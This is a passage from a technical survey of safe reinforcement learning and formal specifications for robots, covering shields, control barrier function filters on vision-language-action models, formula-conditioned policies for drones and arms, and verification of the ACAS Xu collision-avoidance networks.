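The list then stops growing, because an open valve lets in at least as much water as flows out. The remaining states form the *winning region*, from which the controller can keep the tank safe forever. The shield forbids any action that might lead out of this region. For example, it forbids closing the valve at 3 litres, because a second later there may be 2 litres left with two seconds still to wait. It allows closing the valve at 4 litres, because the level can fall only to 1 litre before the valve may open again. It also forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because an open valve can add 6 litres in the three seconds before it may close.

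A check that looked only one second ahead would let the controller open the valve at 97 litres, since the level could reach at most 99 a second later. But the valve would then have to stay open for two more seconds, which could add another 4 litres and overflow the tank.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always leaves the controller at least one action, and that no violation occurs as long as the real environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action creates a risk of violation that no later action can remove.

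A shield can either give the learner a list of allowed actions or replace a forbidden action after the learner has chosen it. Replacement is easier to add to existing software, but it can cause the learner to assign the reward to the wrong action, so Koenighofer and colleagues recommend assigning it to the action the robot carried out. A shield that replaces actions must stay in place after training because the trained policy may still choose forbidden actions.

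### Experiments with and without the shield

In a 9-by-9 grid, a simulated robot had to visit coloured regions in a given order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. Only the learners without a shield received negative rewards. An unshielded learner with an ordinary penalty eventually reached the same top score as the shielded one, but a large penalty kept another unshielded learner from reaching it.

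A simulated car learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of training. On the water tank, learners with and without a shield found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. In the video game Seaquest, a shield that made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out did not change the score. In the 2018 version of the paper, Alshiekh and colleagues added a maze like that of Pac-Man, which the shielded player cleared from the first episode. Each shield with a reported computation time took at most seven seconds to compute.

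Penalties sometimes led to worse results even with a shield. In a larger grid with a moving obstacle, the learner could offer the shield up to three actions in order of preference, and the shield carried out the first safe one. Learners that offered three actions and were not penalized for corrections found the best path, while those that offered only one action or were penalized settled on worse paths.

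All these tasks are small simulations, and the shield had an exact model in the grid tasks. The experiments therefore show how shielding affects learning, but not what happens when the model is wrong. Shielding can handle larger problems because the shield can ignore anything irrelevant to safety, such as a drone's destination. Koenighofer and colleagues report that current methods handle environments with billions of states, though real applications may need far more.

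### When some risk is unavoidable

The tank's shield blocks every action that could lead to a violation, even if the violation is unlikely. For a drone flying near erratic aircraft, every action may carry some risk, and then no such shield exists. *Probabilistic shields* instead allow actions that carry a small risk. A common kind allows an action if the robot could still keep the probability of a violation below a limit by acting as safely as possible afterwards.

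However, the shield allows each action on the assumption that only safe actions will follow, and the robot doesn't have to take safe actions afterwards. Suppose the limit on the probability of failure is 10 per cent over four steps, and a risky action fails one time in ten. The shield allows this action at every step, so a robot that takes it four times fails with probability $1-0.9^4$, or about 34 per cent.

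Heck, Macák and colleagues prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) that no shield can always keep the total risk within a limit and also leave every sufficiently safe policy alone. For example, suppose a robot enters one of two corridors with equal probability. Each has a shortcut that causes a collision one time in ten, and the total risk may not exceed 5 per cent. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one corridor is safe enough, but one that takes it in both is not. When the robot is about to take the shortcut in the first corridor, the shield cannot observe what it would have done in the second. Allowing both shortcuts lets some policies exceed the limit, while blocking either one interferes with a policy that was safe enough.

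Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that allow selected risky actions, and more of them as the system runs, while keeping the total risk below the limit. In their tests, these shields blocked far fewer actions than other shields with the same guarantee.

### A speed limit that depends on the distance

The tank has a finite list of states, while a robot arm moves through a continuous range of positions. For such systems, engineers often use a *control barrier function* $h$, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary of the safe set. The robot may choose any action for which

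$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The robot may approach the boundary, but the closer it gets, the more slowly it must do so.

Take a robot 2 metres from a wall, with $h$ equal to the distance $d$ and $\alpha$ equal to 0.5 per second. If the robot approaches at speed $v$, then $\dot h = -v$ and the condition becomes

$$v \le 0.5\,d$$

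At 2 metres from the wall, the robot may approach at no more than 1 m/s, and at 20 centimetres at no more than 0.1 m/s. If it starts 2 metres away and always drives at this limit, its distance from the wall after $t$ seconds is $2e^{-0.5t}$ metres. It is 74 centimetres away after two seconds and about 1.3 centimetres away after ten, but it never reaches the wall.

A filter placed after the policy picks the allowed action closest to the one that the policy proposed:

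$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \|u-u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x)$$

If the policy outputs 0.8 m/s at 2 metres, the filter leaves that speed unchanged. If the policy outputs 1.5 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s along it, the filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 1 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged.

This works only if the robot can carry out the filter's commands. To follow the curve above, it must brake at up to 0.5 m/s². A heavy robot that can brake at only 0.2 m/s² needs 2.5 metres to stop from 1 m/s, so it hits the wall even though its speed was within the limit at the start. A better barrier function for that robot would depend on its speed as well as its distance from the wall. The filter must also update the speed often enough. If it did so only every three seconds, a robot moving at 1 m/s would reach the wall before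 the first update. In this example, an engineer writes $h$ by hand. The section on the inverted pendulum covers barrier functions that software learns together with the controller.

### Penalty, filter or both

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, compared penalties with enforcement directly. They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles, then measured its success rate in 1,000 random layouts:

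| Added during training | Success with the filter on | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | not reported | 51.4% |
| A penalty for violating the barrier condition | not reported | 91.9% |
| The filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| The filter and the penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Once the filter was removed, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy trained without one. The filter had corrected the policy's mistakes during training, so there was little to discourage it from making them. The penalty applies whenever the policy proposes an action that violates the barrier condition, so the policy is penalized before it hits anything.

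In this experiment, a collision reduced the reward by 1, while a single step at full speed towards the goal added 20, so the figure of 51.4 per cent is not a fair measure of what an ordinary collision penalty can do. A larger penalty might have narrowed the gap, but the robot would still have had to collide to learn from it.

Yang, Werner and colleagues also used the combined method to train a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in simulation. They ran the real robot without a filter because noisy estimates of its position make a filter hard to use. The robot avoided obstacles even when commanded to walk into them. It also climbed steps 30 centimetres high, where it caught its feet and stumbled when using a policy trained without the barrier function. These were individual demonstrations with no success rates, and without the filter the barrier condition no longer guarantees safety on the next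 run.

### Filters on large learned models

To protect a robot during training, engineers need the specification before the first step. They can also add a filter to a policy that somebody else has already trained. Several groups have recently done this with vision-language-action (VLA) models, large neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions. (Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-VLA*, instead train such a model to follow temporal-logic specifications, an approach that the next section covers.)

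*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to put a barrier-function filter after a VLA model. A second model identifies the obstacle in the scene most likely to be in the way. Software locates that obstacle with depth cameras and encloses it in an ellipsoid, and the filter keeps that ellipsoid apart from another around the robot's gripper. Hu and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated arm in 1,600 tabletop episodes, using the VLA model $\pi_{0.5}$. When the gripper could move but not rotate, the filter raised the share of episodes without a collision from 18.7 to 77.9 per cent. The success rate also rose, from 50.9 to 68.1 per cent, partly because the unfiltered arm often knocked over obstacles that then hid the object it had to pick up.

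The shield protects only the gripper, not the rest of the arm. The theorem guarantees that the gripper never hits the obstacle if the system identifies the right obstacle and both ellipsoids completely enclose their objects. In practice, the second model sometimes identifies the wrong obstacle. The software also discards the outermost fifth of the measured points as probable errors, which can leave part of a real obstacle outside its ellipsoid.

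Later filters relax some of these limits. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, track objects continuously so that the filter can handle moving obstacles, and report up to 43 per cent fewer collisions than earlier filters. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, protect the whole arm and whatever it is holding. They build a three-dimensional map of occupied space, then solve an equation whose solution is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in free space, which gives them a barrier function for the entire scene. They compared their filter with that of Hu and colleagues on the same simulated tasks, under slightly different rules:

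| Method | No collision | Task completed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ without a filter | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| Hu and colleagues' filter | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues' filter, ignoring the held object | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues' full filter | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

Compared with the earlier filter, the full filter cut the share of episodes with a collision from 27 to about 9 per cent. It did not increase the share in which the arm completed the task safely, because it prevented some collisions by stopping the arm from finishing. On tasks that varied the object to pick up, success fell from 49.5 per cent without a filter to 39.0 per cent with it, but safe success rose from 20.8 to 38.2 per cent.

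Wilkinson and colleagues also ran their filter on a real Franka arm. They trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on 430 demonstrations of putting a banana into a bowl, none with obstacles. Without the filter, the arm hit several objects on a cluttered table; with the filter, it completed the task without hitting any. In another trial, a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace while the arm moved the banana twice, and the barrier function stayed positive throughout. These runs show that the method can work on a real arm around people, but there are too few to estimate a failure rate.

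The filter can only handle obstacles that move below a certain speed. It updates the barrier function 40 times a second, so a hand moving at 1 m/s travels 2.5 cm between updates. The motors may also be too slow to move the arm away from a faster object in time.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The only part of the office patrol formula that Manganaris and colleagues classify as a safety requirement is that the robot stays out of the conference room while people are using it. The shields described here can enforce that part, but they cannot make the robot visit the offices or the break room. They would not intervene if the robot never left the storage room, because staying there does not violate the safety requirement.

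The shield can even make the patrol impossible. If people can walk into the conference room at any moment, someone might enter at the same time as the robot. The game covers this worst case, so the shield keeps the robot out even when the room is empty. If the only route to one of the offices leads through that room, the robot can never complete a round. An engineer could change the model so that people wait outside while the robot is in the room, but then the guarantee holds only if people actually wait.

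A deadline lets the shield enforce part of the task, because "charge at least once every 360 minutes" is a safety property. The shield can force the robot to set off while there is still time to reach the charger, if the model sets an upper limit on the journey time.

Filters can also leave a robot stuck because they change the next action as little as possible and do not plan a way round obstacles. If the goal is directly behind the wall in the earlier example, a robot whose policy always heads straight for the goal will creep towards the wall forever. Wilkinson and colleagues saw similar failures when the arm needed a long detour but the VLA model kept outputting a short, unsafe movement. Hu and colleagues found that a detour can also take the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training data, such as unusually high ones, where the model may behave erratically.

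The guarantee also depends on the model and the sensors. In the water-tank game, the controller wins automatically if the tank behaves in a way the model rules out, so the theorem does not apply if a pipe bursts and the tank loses 5 litres a second. Wilkinson and colleagues' filter cannot protect the arm from an obstacle that its cameras and laser scanners do not detect, or a held object that slips too far in the gripper.

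A shield also cannot detect a mistake in its own specification. If the tank holds 80 litres but the engineer wrote 100, the shield lets the controller open the valve at 79 litres, and the tank can overflow. The Franka arm has to touch the banana and the bowl, so the software finds a box around each and removes everything inside it from the obstacle map. If someone reaching for the banana has their fingers inside its box, the filter treats that space as free.

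## Drones and robot arms that receive their specification after training

The office patrol robot learned to satisfy a single formula. If the building manager adds a third office to the round, the formula and its automaton change, and the robot has to train again. Several groups have instead trained one policy that takes the formula as an input, along with the robot's observations. An operator can then write a new specification after training, and the robot tries to carry it out without further training.

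In these systems, the operator writes the specification as a formula after training but before the robot moves, so a monitor can still check the trajectory against it.

### One policy for many formulas

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) breaks formulas into pieces that a robot can practise in advance. It converts the formula into an automaton that contains every way of satisfying it. A search from the current automaton state then finds each path that leads to an accepting state and loops back to it. Each path becomes a *reach-avoid sequence*, which lists for every step the labels to reach, which move the automaton forward along the path, and the labels to avoid, which move it somewhere else.

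Take a robot among coloured regions and the formula

$$(\mathsf{F}\,\text{green} \vee \mathsf{F}\,\text{yellow}) \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{blue}$$

The robot can satisfy the specification by reaching either green or yellow while avoiding blue. For an unending task, such as "keep visiting blue and green", the method cuts off the infinite sequence after a fixed number of rounds.

Training uses random reach-avoid sequences instead of formulas. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws a sequence and gives it to the policy as an input. The reward is 1 if the robot completes the sequence and −1 if it enters a region it should avoid. Sequences start with one step and get longer as the robot improves. A second network learns to estimate how much reward the policy will receive on a given sequence from a given position.

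When the robot receives a formula, software builds the automaton, lists the sequences and picks the one with the highest estimate. If blue regions surround the green one, the estimates might be 0.6 for green and 0.9 for yellow, so the robot heads for yellow. The software chooses again whenever the automaton changes state.

Some earlier methods planned one subgoal at a time. With these methods, a robot told to visit blue and then green goes to the nearest blue region, even if another blue region is right beside the green one. DeepLTL's policy receives the whole sequence, so it can learn to take the better route. On 16 complicated formulas in three simulated worlds, it succeeded in 86 to 100 per cent of runs, while two earlier methods succeeded in 7 to 100 per cent and 0 to 100 per cent. In the world of coloured regions, DeepLTL typically needed about a third fewer steps than the better of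 the two.

Part of that speed comes from discounting every step, which rewards the robot for finishing early. Jackermeier and Abate accept that the fastest policy may not be the most likely to satisfy the formula. The same trade-off favoured the wrong policy in the patrol example. For an operator who prefers reliability, their method also works with discounting only at accepting states.

### New formulas, new robots, new surroundings

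Generalising to new formulas is the whole purpose of such a policy, and Guo and colleagues built SpecRLBench to measure it. They compared five methods in a grid of letters, in a field of coloured zones and on a simulated robot arm. In each setting they used five formulas of the kind that the methods had met in training and five unfamiliar ones, mostly longer. The table gives success rates on the familiar formulas, then on the unfamiliar ones:

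| Method | Letters | Zones | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59% → 1% | 58% → 4% | 37% → 0% |
| GCRL-LTL | 76% → 66% | 85% → 63% | 90% → 82% |
| RAD-embeddings | 91% → 79% | 92% → 69% | 96% → 75% |
| DeepLTL | 83% → 70% | 84% → 71% | 98% → 95% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% → 94% | 98% → 96% | 100% → 100% |

LTL2Action feeds the structure of the entire formula into a neural network, and its performance drops sharply when that structure is new. GenZ-LTL gives its policy only the current subgoal and what to avoid on the way there, so the eighth step of a long formula produces the same kind of input as the first step of a short one. On unfamiliar formulas in the zones, GenZ-LTL's successful runs took 499 steps on average and DeepLTL's took 565, even though planning for one subgoal at a time should make runs longer, as in the example of the two blue regions. Guo and colleagues also developed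 GenZ-LTL, so the benchmark may favor it, but they used the official code for every method and gave all five the same amount of training.

Unending tasks were harder. A robot that had to keep visiting two zones forever and stay out of the others entered a forbidden zone in 34 per cent of runs with DeepLTL and 4 per cent with GenZ-LTL. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to how the methods treat safety. DeepLTL avoids a label only if the label would lower the estimated reward by more than a set threshold, and no single threshold suits every formula. If the risk per step stayed constant, GenZ-LTL's rate would rise to about a third in runs ten times as long.

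Even on familiar formulas, success rates fell and violations rose when Guo and colleagues replaced a simple moving point with a wheeled car and then a four-legged robot. The same happened when they replaced distance sensors with cameras and when they made the zones move.

The researchers also used policies trained on one robot to control two robots under a joint formula, with a central program dividing the work. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 80 per cent of runs when each robot had its own task, and in 69 per cent when both had to be in the same zone at once. The corresponding rates for DeepLTL were 63 and 51 per cent. The tests ignored collisions between the robots, which an operator would have to account for.

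The new formulas in these tests all use propositions from training. A policy that has practised with green, blue, magenta and yellow zones can follow a new formula about those four colours, but it has never practised going to a red zone. Guo and colleagues list new propositions among the unsolved problems. The designers therefore still have to choose, before training, the propositions that later specifications can use.

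### Logic-VLA: a drone with an instruction and a formula

A vision-language-action model already accepts new tasks in ordinary words. An instruction such as "fly to the shelf, then to the loading bay" leaves out how high the drone may fly and how soon it must arrive. In Logic-VLA, Wang and colleagues keep the instruction and add a signal temporal logic formula for these details. Suppose the drone must stay below 3 metres for the first 20 seconds and get past the 8-metre line within 30 seconds:

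$$\mathsf{G}_{[0,20]}(z \le 3) \;\wedge\; \mathsf{F}_{[0,30]}(x \ge 8)$$

Software turns the formula into a graph with one node for each operator and each comparison:

| Node | Time window | Coordinate and threshold | Connects to |
|---|---|---|---|
| and | none | none | nothing (top of the graph) |
| always | 0 to 20 | none | and |
| ≤ | none | $z$, 3 | always |
| eventually | 0 to 30 | none | and |
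| ≥ | none | $x$, 8 | eventually |

Each row becomes a short list of numbers. A graph neural network passes information from each node to the one above it, so the node for "always" reflects the height limit below it. The network then averages the nodes into a single vector. Another learned layer converts the vector into a few tokens, the units in which the model processes images and text, and appends them to the tokens for the camera images and the instruction.

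At first these tokens are meaningless to the model, so Wang and colleagues train the graph network beforehand to help predict the robustness of recorded flights under many formulas. Predicting this well requires the thresholds, the time windows and the way the parts combine, so the vector has to retain them. Skipping this step lowered the satisfaction rate on familiar formulas by 15 percentage points in a test that used only the first of the two training stages described below.

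### Training on flights that nobody flew for a formula

The training data began as 3,000 collision-free flights by a simulated quadcopter, covering six navigation tasks in ten warehouses. Wang and colleagues first tuned $\pi_{0.5}$, the VLA model used in the filter experiments, on these flights without any formulas. The resulting base policy can do the tasks but has no input for a specification.

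They then generated formulas at random from 90 templates and used a monitor to check which flights satisfied which formulas. The same flight can satisfy one formula and violate another, so nobody had to fly again to demonstrate each requirement. After filtering, they had 1,224 formulas and 8,886 examples of flights that satisfy them.

In the first stage of tuning, the model imitates these satisfying flights, with the formula as an extra input. The second stage uses 13,494 pairs of flights. Both flights in a pair have the same instruction, the same warehouse and similar starting points, but one clearly satisfies the formula and the other clearly violates it. For each pair, the algorithm measures how badly the model reproduces the actions of the satisfying flight, $\ell^+$, and of the violating flight, $\ell^-$. It compares both errors with those of a frozen copy of the model from the end of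 the first stage:

$$\Delta = \beta\,\big[(\ell^+_{\text{frozen}} - \ell^+) - (\ell^-_{\text{frozen}} - \ell^-)\big]$$

Here $\beta$ is a positive constant. $\Delta$ grows when the model improves more on the satisfying flight than on the violating one. Training pushes $\Delta$ towards a fixed positive target so that the model does not keep widening this difference indefinitely.

The model could also increase $\Delta$ by getting worse on both flights. Suppose both errors start at 1.0, then rise to 1.2 on the satisfying flight and 1.6 on the violating one. With $\beta = 1$, $\Delta$ rises from 0 to 0.4, even though the model has become less accurate on the satisfying flight. Wang and colleagues add a penalty whenever the model's error on the satisfying flight exceeds the frozen copy's. In this example, it does so by 0.2.

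### How often the drone satisfied its formula

Wang and colleagues tested the finished policy on formulas from training, on formulas with familiar structures but new thresholds and times, and on formulas from three templates that they had held back:

| Formulas | Test flights | Formula satisfied, base → Logic-VLA | Task completed, base → Logic-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| From training | 600 | 41.3% → 82.0% | 90.5% → 89.0% |
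| New numbers | 990 | 50.0% → 74.8% | 93.9% → 92.2% |
| New structure | 560 | 56.8% → 82.0% | 89.3% → 87.5% |

Satisfaction rose by 24.8 to 40.7 percentage points, and ordinary task success fell by at most 1.8 points. The base policy satisfied about half the formulas without receiving them, because many random requirements happen to fit an ordinary flight. On formulas with new numbers, Logic-VLA cut the share of violations from 50 to 25 per cent. In the table, new structures look easier than new numbers, but the researchers held back only three templates, so this may reflect which three they chose.

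The worst flights also improved. On formulas with new numbers, the lowest robustness rose from −5.80 to −3.79 in the units of the drone's coordinates, which is still a large miss.

Wang and colleagues report specification satisfaction and task success separately, at 74.8 and 92.2 per cent, but an operator wants both on the same flight. The share of flights that achieved both could be anywhere from 67.0 to 74.8 per cent.

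The comparison with other training methods supports the use of matched pairs. Imitation alone reached 61.7 per cent satisfaction on the training formulas, 20 points below the full method. A version trained to maximise robustness directly reached 78.8 per cent at its stronger setting, but it completed the task in only 45.0 per cent of flights. Its average robustness was 2.33, against 0.81 for Logic-VLA. Matched pairs only teach the model to prefer flights that satisfy the formula over flights that violate it. Maximising robustness also rewards the drone for going far beyond the requirement, even when that takes it away from its targets. For example, flying two metres under a height limit scores higher than flying half a metre under it.

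The evidence for the graph is weaker. When Wang and colleagues wrote the formula as text in the instruction and trained the model in the same two stages, the model satisfied 70.1 per cent of the formulas with new numbers. Using the graph raised that figure by less than five percentage points.

The tests were also narrow. All the formulas concern the drone's own coordinates, such as its height, and none involves a person or an obstacle. The simulator moved the drone to the positions that the policy chose, so the results do not show how well a real drone would follow those commands. Wang and colleagues describe a policy that receives the current observation, the instruction and the formula, but no clock or record of the flight so far. Such a policy would have difficulty telling when a 20-second height limit no longer applies.

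### A formula in place of the instruction

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions*, remove the instruction altogether. Their model, TL-VLA, controls robot arms and receives its task only as a temporal-logic formula about objects, for example

$$\mathsf{F}_{[0,H]}\big(\text{on}(\text{cup},\text{tray}) \wedge \text{closed}(\text{drawer})\big)$$

A graph network encodes the formula, and another component links the objects in the formula to what the cameras show. The model is pretrained on robot data before it trains on particular tasks. During pretraining, part of the formula's encoding has to match the encoding of an ordinary instruction for the same task, while another part preserves the formula's order and structure.

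The main test was CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm attempts five subtasks in a row and stops at the first failure. The chain length is the number it completes. Over 1,000 such sequences, Liu and colleagues found:

| Pretraining on robot data | Task given as | Average chain length | All five completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | language | 3.485 | 48.6% |
| None | formula | 2.685 | 30.8% |
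| Actions only | language | 3.610 | 53.5% |
| Actions only | formula | 3.578 | 54.5% |
| Actions and formula encoding | formula | 3.800 | 62.3% |

Without the pretraining, formulas did much worse than plain language, probably because the underlying model, Qwen3-VL, had been trained on a vast amount of ordinary text but not on these graphs. After the full pretraining, the average chain length with formulas rose from 2.685 to 3.800, above the 3.485 for language.

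Most of that rise came from pretraining on the same robot data, with the model learning only to predict actions. This alone brought the figure to 3.578, about the same as language with that pretraining. The formula encoding added the last 0.222. Liu and colleagues trained each policy only once, so chance variation between training runs could account for some of this. They also adapted Logic-VLA to the benchmark, where it averaged 3.686 using both an instruction and a formula.

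In CALVIN, the policy receives one subtask at a time, so the benchmark does not test whether it can follow a long formula. A second benchmark tests this with tasks such as swapping two bowls, using an empty plate as a temporary place for one of them. TL-VLA completed 65 per cent of its trials on this benchmark, while a comparable model given ordinary instructions completed 45 per cent. TL-VLA has no memory of earlier steps and no automaton to record progress, so it has to infer from the current image which stage it has reached. The position of the bowls often shows the stage, but the view from a corridor in the office patrol would not.

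### Planning from the formula, or training for it

Another way to use a late specification is to keep it out of the neural network that moves the robot. In *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model writes an STL formula from the instruction and a picture of the scene. (The capture-the-flag study examines whether people can tell if such a formula matches what they meant.) Software splits the formula into subtasks and attaches every lasting constraint, such as a region to avoid, to each one. A conventional planner finds a path, and a controller follows it while trying to keep robustness high over the next 1.6 seconds. If a monitor detects a violation or a missed deadline, it sends the language model a record of what happened, and the model makes a new plan.

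In one test, the robot had to close a drawer that a ketchup bottle was blocking. The system succeeded in 11 of 20 trials with the record, which showed the drawer stuck at the same position, and in 4 without it.

On 49 simulated tasks with extra requirements, STeP completed 80 per cent without a violation, compared with 14 per cent for SmolVLA, a small VLA model. The comparison favours STeP, which read the objects' exact positions from the simulator. A version of STeP that had the same information but used a cost function instead of a formula reached 20 per cent. It completed only 27 per cent of the tasks even when violations were ignored, so it mostly failed by not completing the task rather than by violating a requirement. On a real arm, where STeP had to locate objects with a camera, it beat the cost-function version in all four types of task, by up to 45 points.

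The short planning horizon is a weakness. Torshizi and colleagues note that a deadline has little influence on the controller until it is near, so a robot that has fallen behind schedule may not speed up in time.

*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) returns to fixing the specification before training, with a separate policy for each STL formula, and leaves only the timetable to be chosen afterwards. If a four-legged robot must visit two regions within 160 steps and avoid a third, the policy takes two planned arrival times as inputs. Before the robot sets off, the algorithm tries many timetables and picks the one with the highest estimated reward. Some timetables send the robot to the first region first and others to the second, so a single policy can do the task in either order. Over ten formulas per robot, the success rate was 86 per cent for a simulated quadcopter and 62 per cent for the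 four-legged robot, on which most competing methods stayed below 10 per cent. Meng and colleagues say they cannot guarantee finding the best policy, and the method does not cover formulas with "or" or requirements to keep returning somewhere.

### When the formula and the task conflict

Logic-VLA takes requirements from both an instruction and a formula, and the two can conflict. If the instruction sends the drone to a shelf at the 8-metre line and the formula keeps it below the 5-metre line for the whole flight, no flight can satisfy both. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that this does not happen. Their training data could not have prepared the model for such a conflict, because the flight in every example satisfies the formula and follows the instruction. A synthesis algorithm would report that the task is impossible, but a VLA model outputs a flight path anyway, so the operator learns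 of the conflict when the drone misses the shelf or crosses the 5-metre line.

Results in *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the assumption fails quite often on ordinary household tasks. They wrote STL safety requirements for two existing sets of simulated robot-arm tasks and checked 24 VLA models that had never received these requirements. Among other limits, the arm must not press on furniture with more than 200 newtons, push an object that isn't part of the task more than 5 millimetres, or tilt what it carries by more than 15 degrees.

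This specification was written after training, so it would be tempting to fit it to the results. Fan and colleagues guard against that by taking the thresholds from safety standards, hardware limits and earlier benchmarks, not from the models' behaviour.

Some tasks cannot be done within these limits. Putting a bottle into a wine rack requires tilting it, so Fan and colleagues drop the tilt limit for that entire task. But the robot needs to tilt the bottle only at the rack and could spill it on the way there. A formula with "until" could require the bottle to stay upright until it reaches the rack.

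Other conflicts appeared only in the results. When the task was to move an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run of every model broke at least one limit. Either the task as set up requires the violation or all the models learned the same avoidable behavior, and Fan and colleagues do not claim to know which. In three other tasks, even the model that broke limits least often did so in more than half of its successful runs.

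Safety also varied between models on the same tasks, so conflicts do not explain all the violations. The fifteen tabletop models with success rates above 90 per cent still broke a limit in 18 to 28 per cent of their runs. In the kitchen tasks, between 38 and 56 per cent of each model's successful runs included a violation. The exact shares depend on the thresholds and on simulated contact forces, which can be inaccurate. In a small trial on a real arm, people who watched the videos judged 4 of 26 successful runs unsafe.

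Fan and colleagues then used the limits for training, again with pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair completed the task, but only one stayed within the limits. Tuning $\pi_{0.5}$ on 607 such pairs raised its share of safe runs on one group of tasks from 85.0 to 90.8 per cent, averaged over three training runs, while its success rate fell from 99.5 to 98.7 per cent. Unlike Logic-VLA, the tuned model was trained on these particular limits and cannot take new ones.

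### The next flight

A higher satisfaction rate does not guarantee that any single run will satisfy its formula. Logic-VLA's rate of 74.8 per cent is an average over 99 combinations of formula, task and warehouse, with ten flights for each. The average would be about the same if the drone always satisfied three quarters of the formulas and never satisfied the rest. An operator who gives the drone a formula with new numbers therefore cannot tell from the average whether it will satisfy that formula.

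The operator has the formula before the flight, so they can first test the drone against it in a simulator. About 300 simulated flights without a violation give 95 per cent confidence that the drone violates the formula less than 1 per cent of the time, and a different formula requires another 300 flights. The operator could also add one of the filters described earlier for the safety part of a formula.

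A simulator can also check a planned motion before the robot carries it out. Liu and colleagues tested TL-VLA on 128 new formulas that combined goals, deadlines and obstacles. The first motion it generated satisfied the formula 18.75 per cent of the time. When it generated 256 candidates and a program checked each one against the formula, at least one passed in 59.64 per cent of cases. A passing candidate has satisfied the formula only in simulation, and the real arm may move differently. If none passed, the operator would find out before the arm moved.

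## Aircraft collision avoidance: checking the networks, then the whole flight

Tests of a drone or a robot arm can miss a violation that a proof would rule out. One of the most studied attempts at such a proof concerns ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks another aircraft, the *intruder*, and once a second advises its own aircraft, the *ownship*, to turn or carry on.

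The system's designers computed the advice in advance by solving a form of Markov decision process that balanced the risk of a collision against unnecessary alerts, and stored it in a table. The table needed more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained neural networks to reproduce it. An early prototype used 45 small networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes.

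Each network receives five numbers: the distance $\rho$ to the intruder, the angle $\theta$ at which the intruder appears relative to the ownship's heading, the intruder's heading $\psi$ relative to the ownship's, and the two aircraft's speeds. The previous advice and the time $\tau$ until the aircraft are no longer separated in altitude determine which of the 45 networks is used. The network scores five options, and the option with the lowest score becomes the advice. The options are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

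### Ten properties of a single answer

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten properties that the networks should have and built a program, also called Reluplex, to check them. Each property requires the scores to meet a certain condition for every input in a certain region. Here are three of them, with distances in feet, angles in radians, speeds in feet per second, and $y$ for a score.

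Property 1: if the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold.

$$\rho \ge 55{,}947.691,\; v_{\text{own}} \ge 1145,\; v_{\text{int}} \le 60 \;\Rightarrow\; y_{\text{clear}} \le 1500$$

Property 3: if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is not "clear of conflict".

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\; |\theta| \le 0.06,\; \psi \ge 3.10,\; v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\; v_{\text{int}} \ge 960 \;\Rightarrow\; y_{\text{clear}} > \min(y)$$

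Property 5: if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn.

$$250 \le \rho \le 400,\; 0.2 \le \theta \le 0.4,\; -\pi \le \psi \le -\pi + 0.005,\; 100 \le v_{\text{own}} \le 400,\; 0 \le v_{\text{int}} \le 400 \;\Rightarrow\; y_{\text{strong right}} = \min(y)$$

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, slow intruder: low score for "clear" | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
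| 2. Distant, slow intruder: "clear" is never the worst option | 36 | proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear" | 42 | proved | 8 hours |
| 4. Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly: not "clear" | 42 | proved | 3 hours |
| 5. Intruder near, from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
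| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: "clear" or weak left | 1 | violated | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 6 hours |

The violation of property 8 exposed an input on which the network's advice differed from the table's, and Katz and colleagues planned to correct this by retraining. Thirty-five networks violated property 2, but the researchers later learned that this was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice. That may well be right, but such a decision is safer to make before seeing the results.

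### Two units, four cases

The networks are built from *rectified linear units* (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. It is therefore linear in each of its two states, active and inactive, and a verifier can examine each state separately.

Take a network with one input $x$ and two units:

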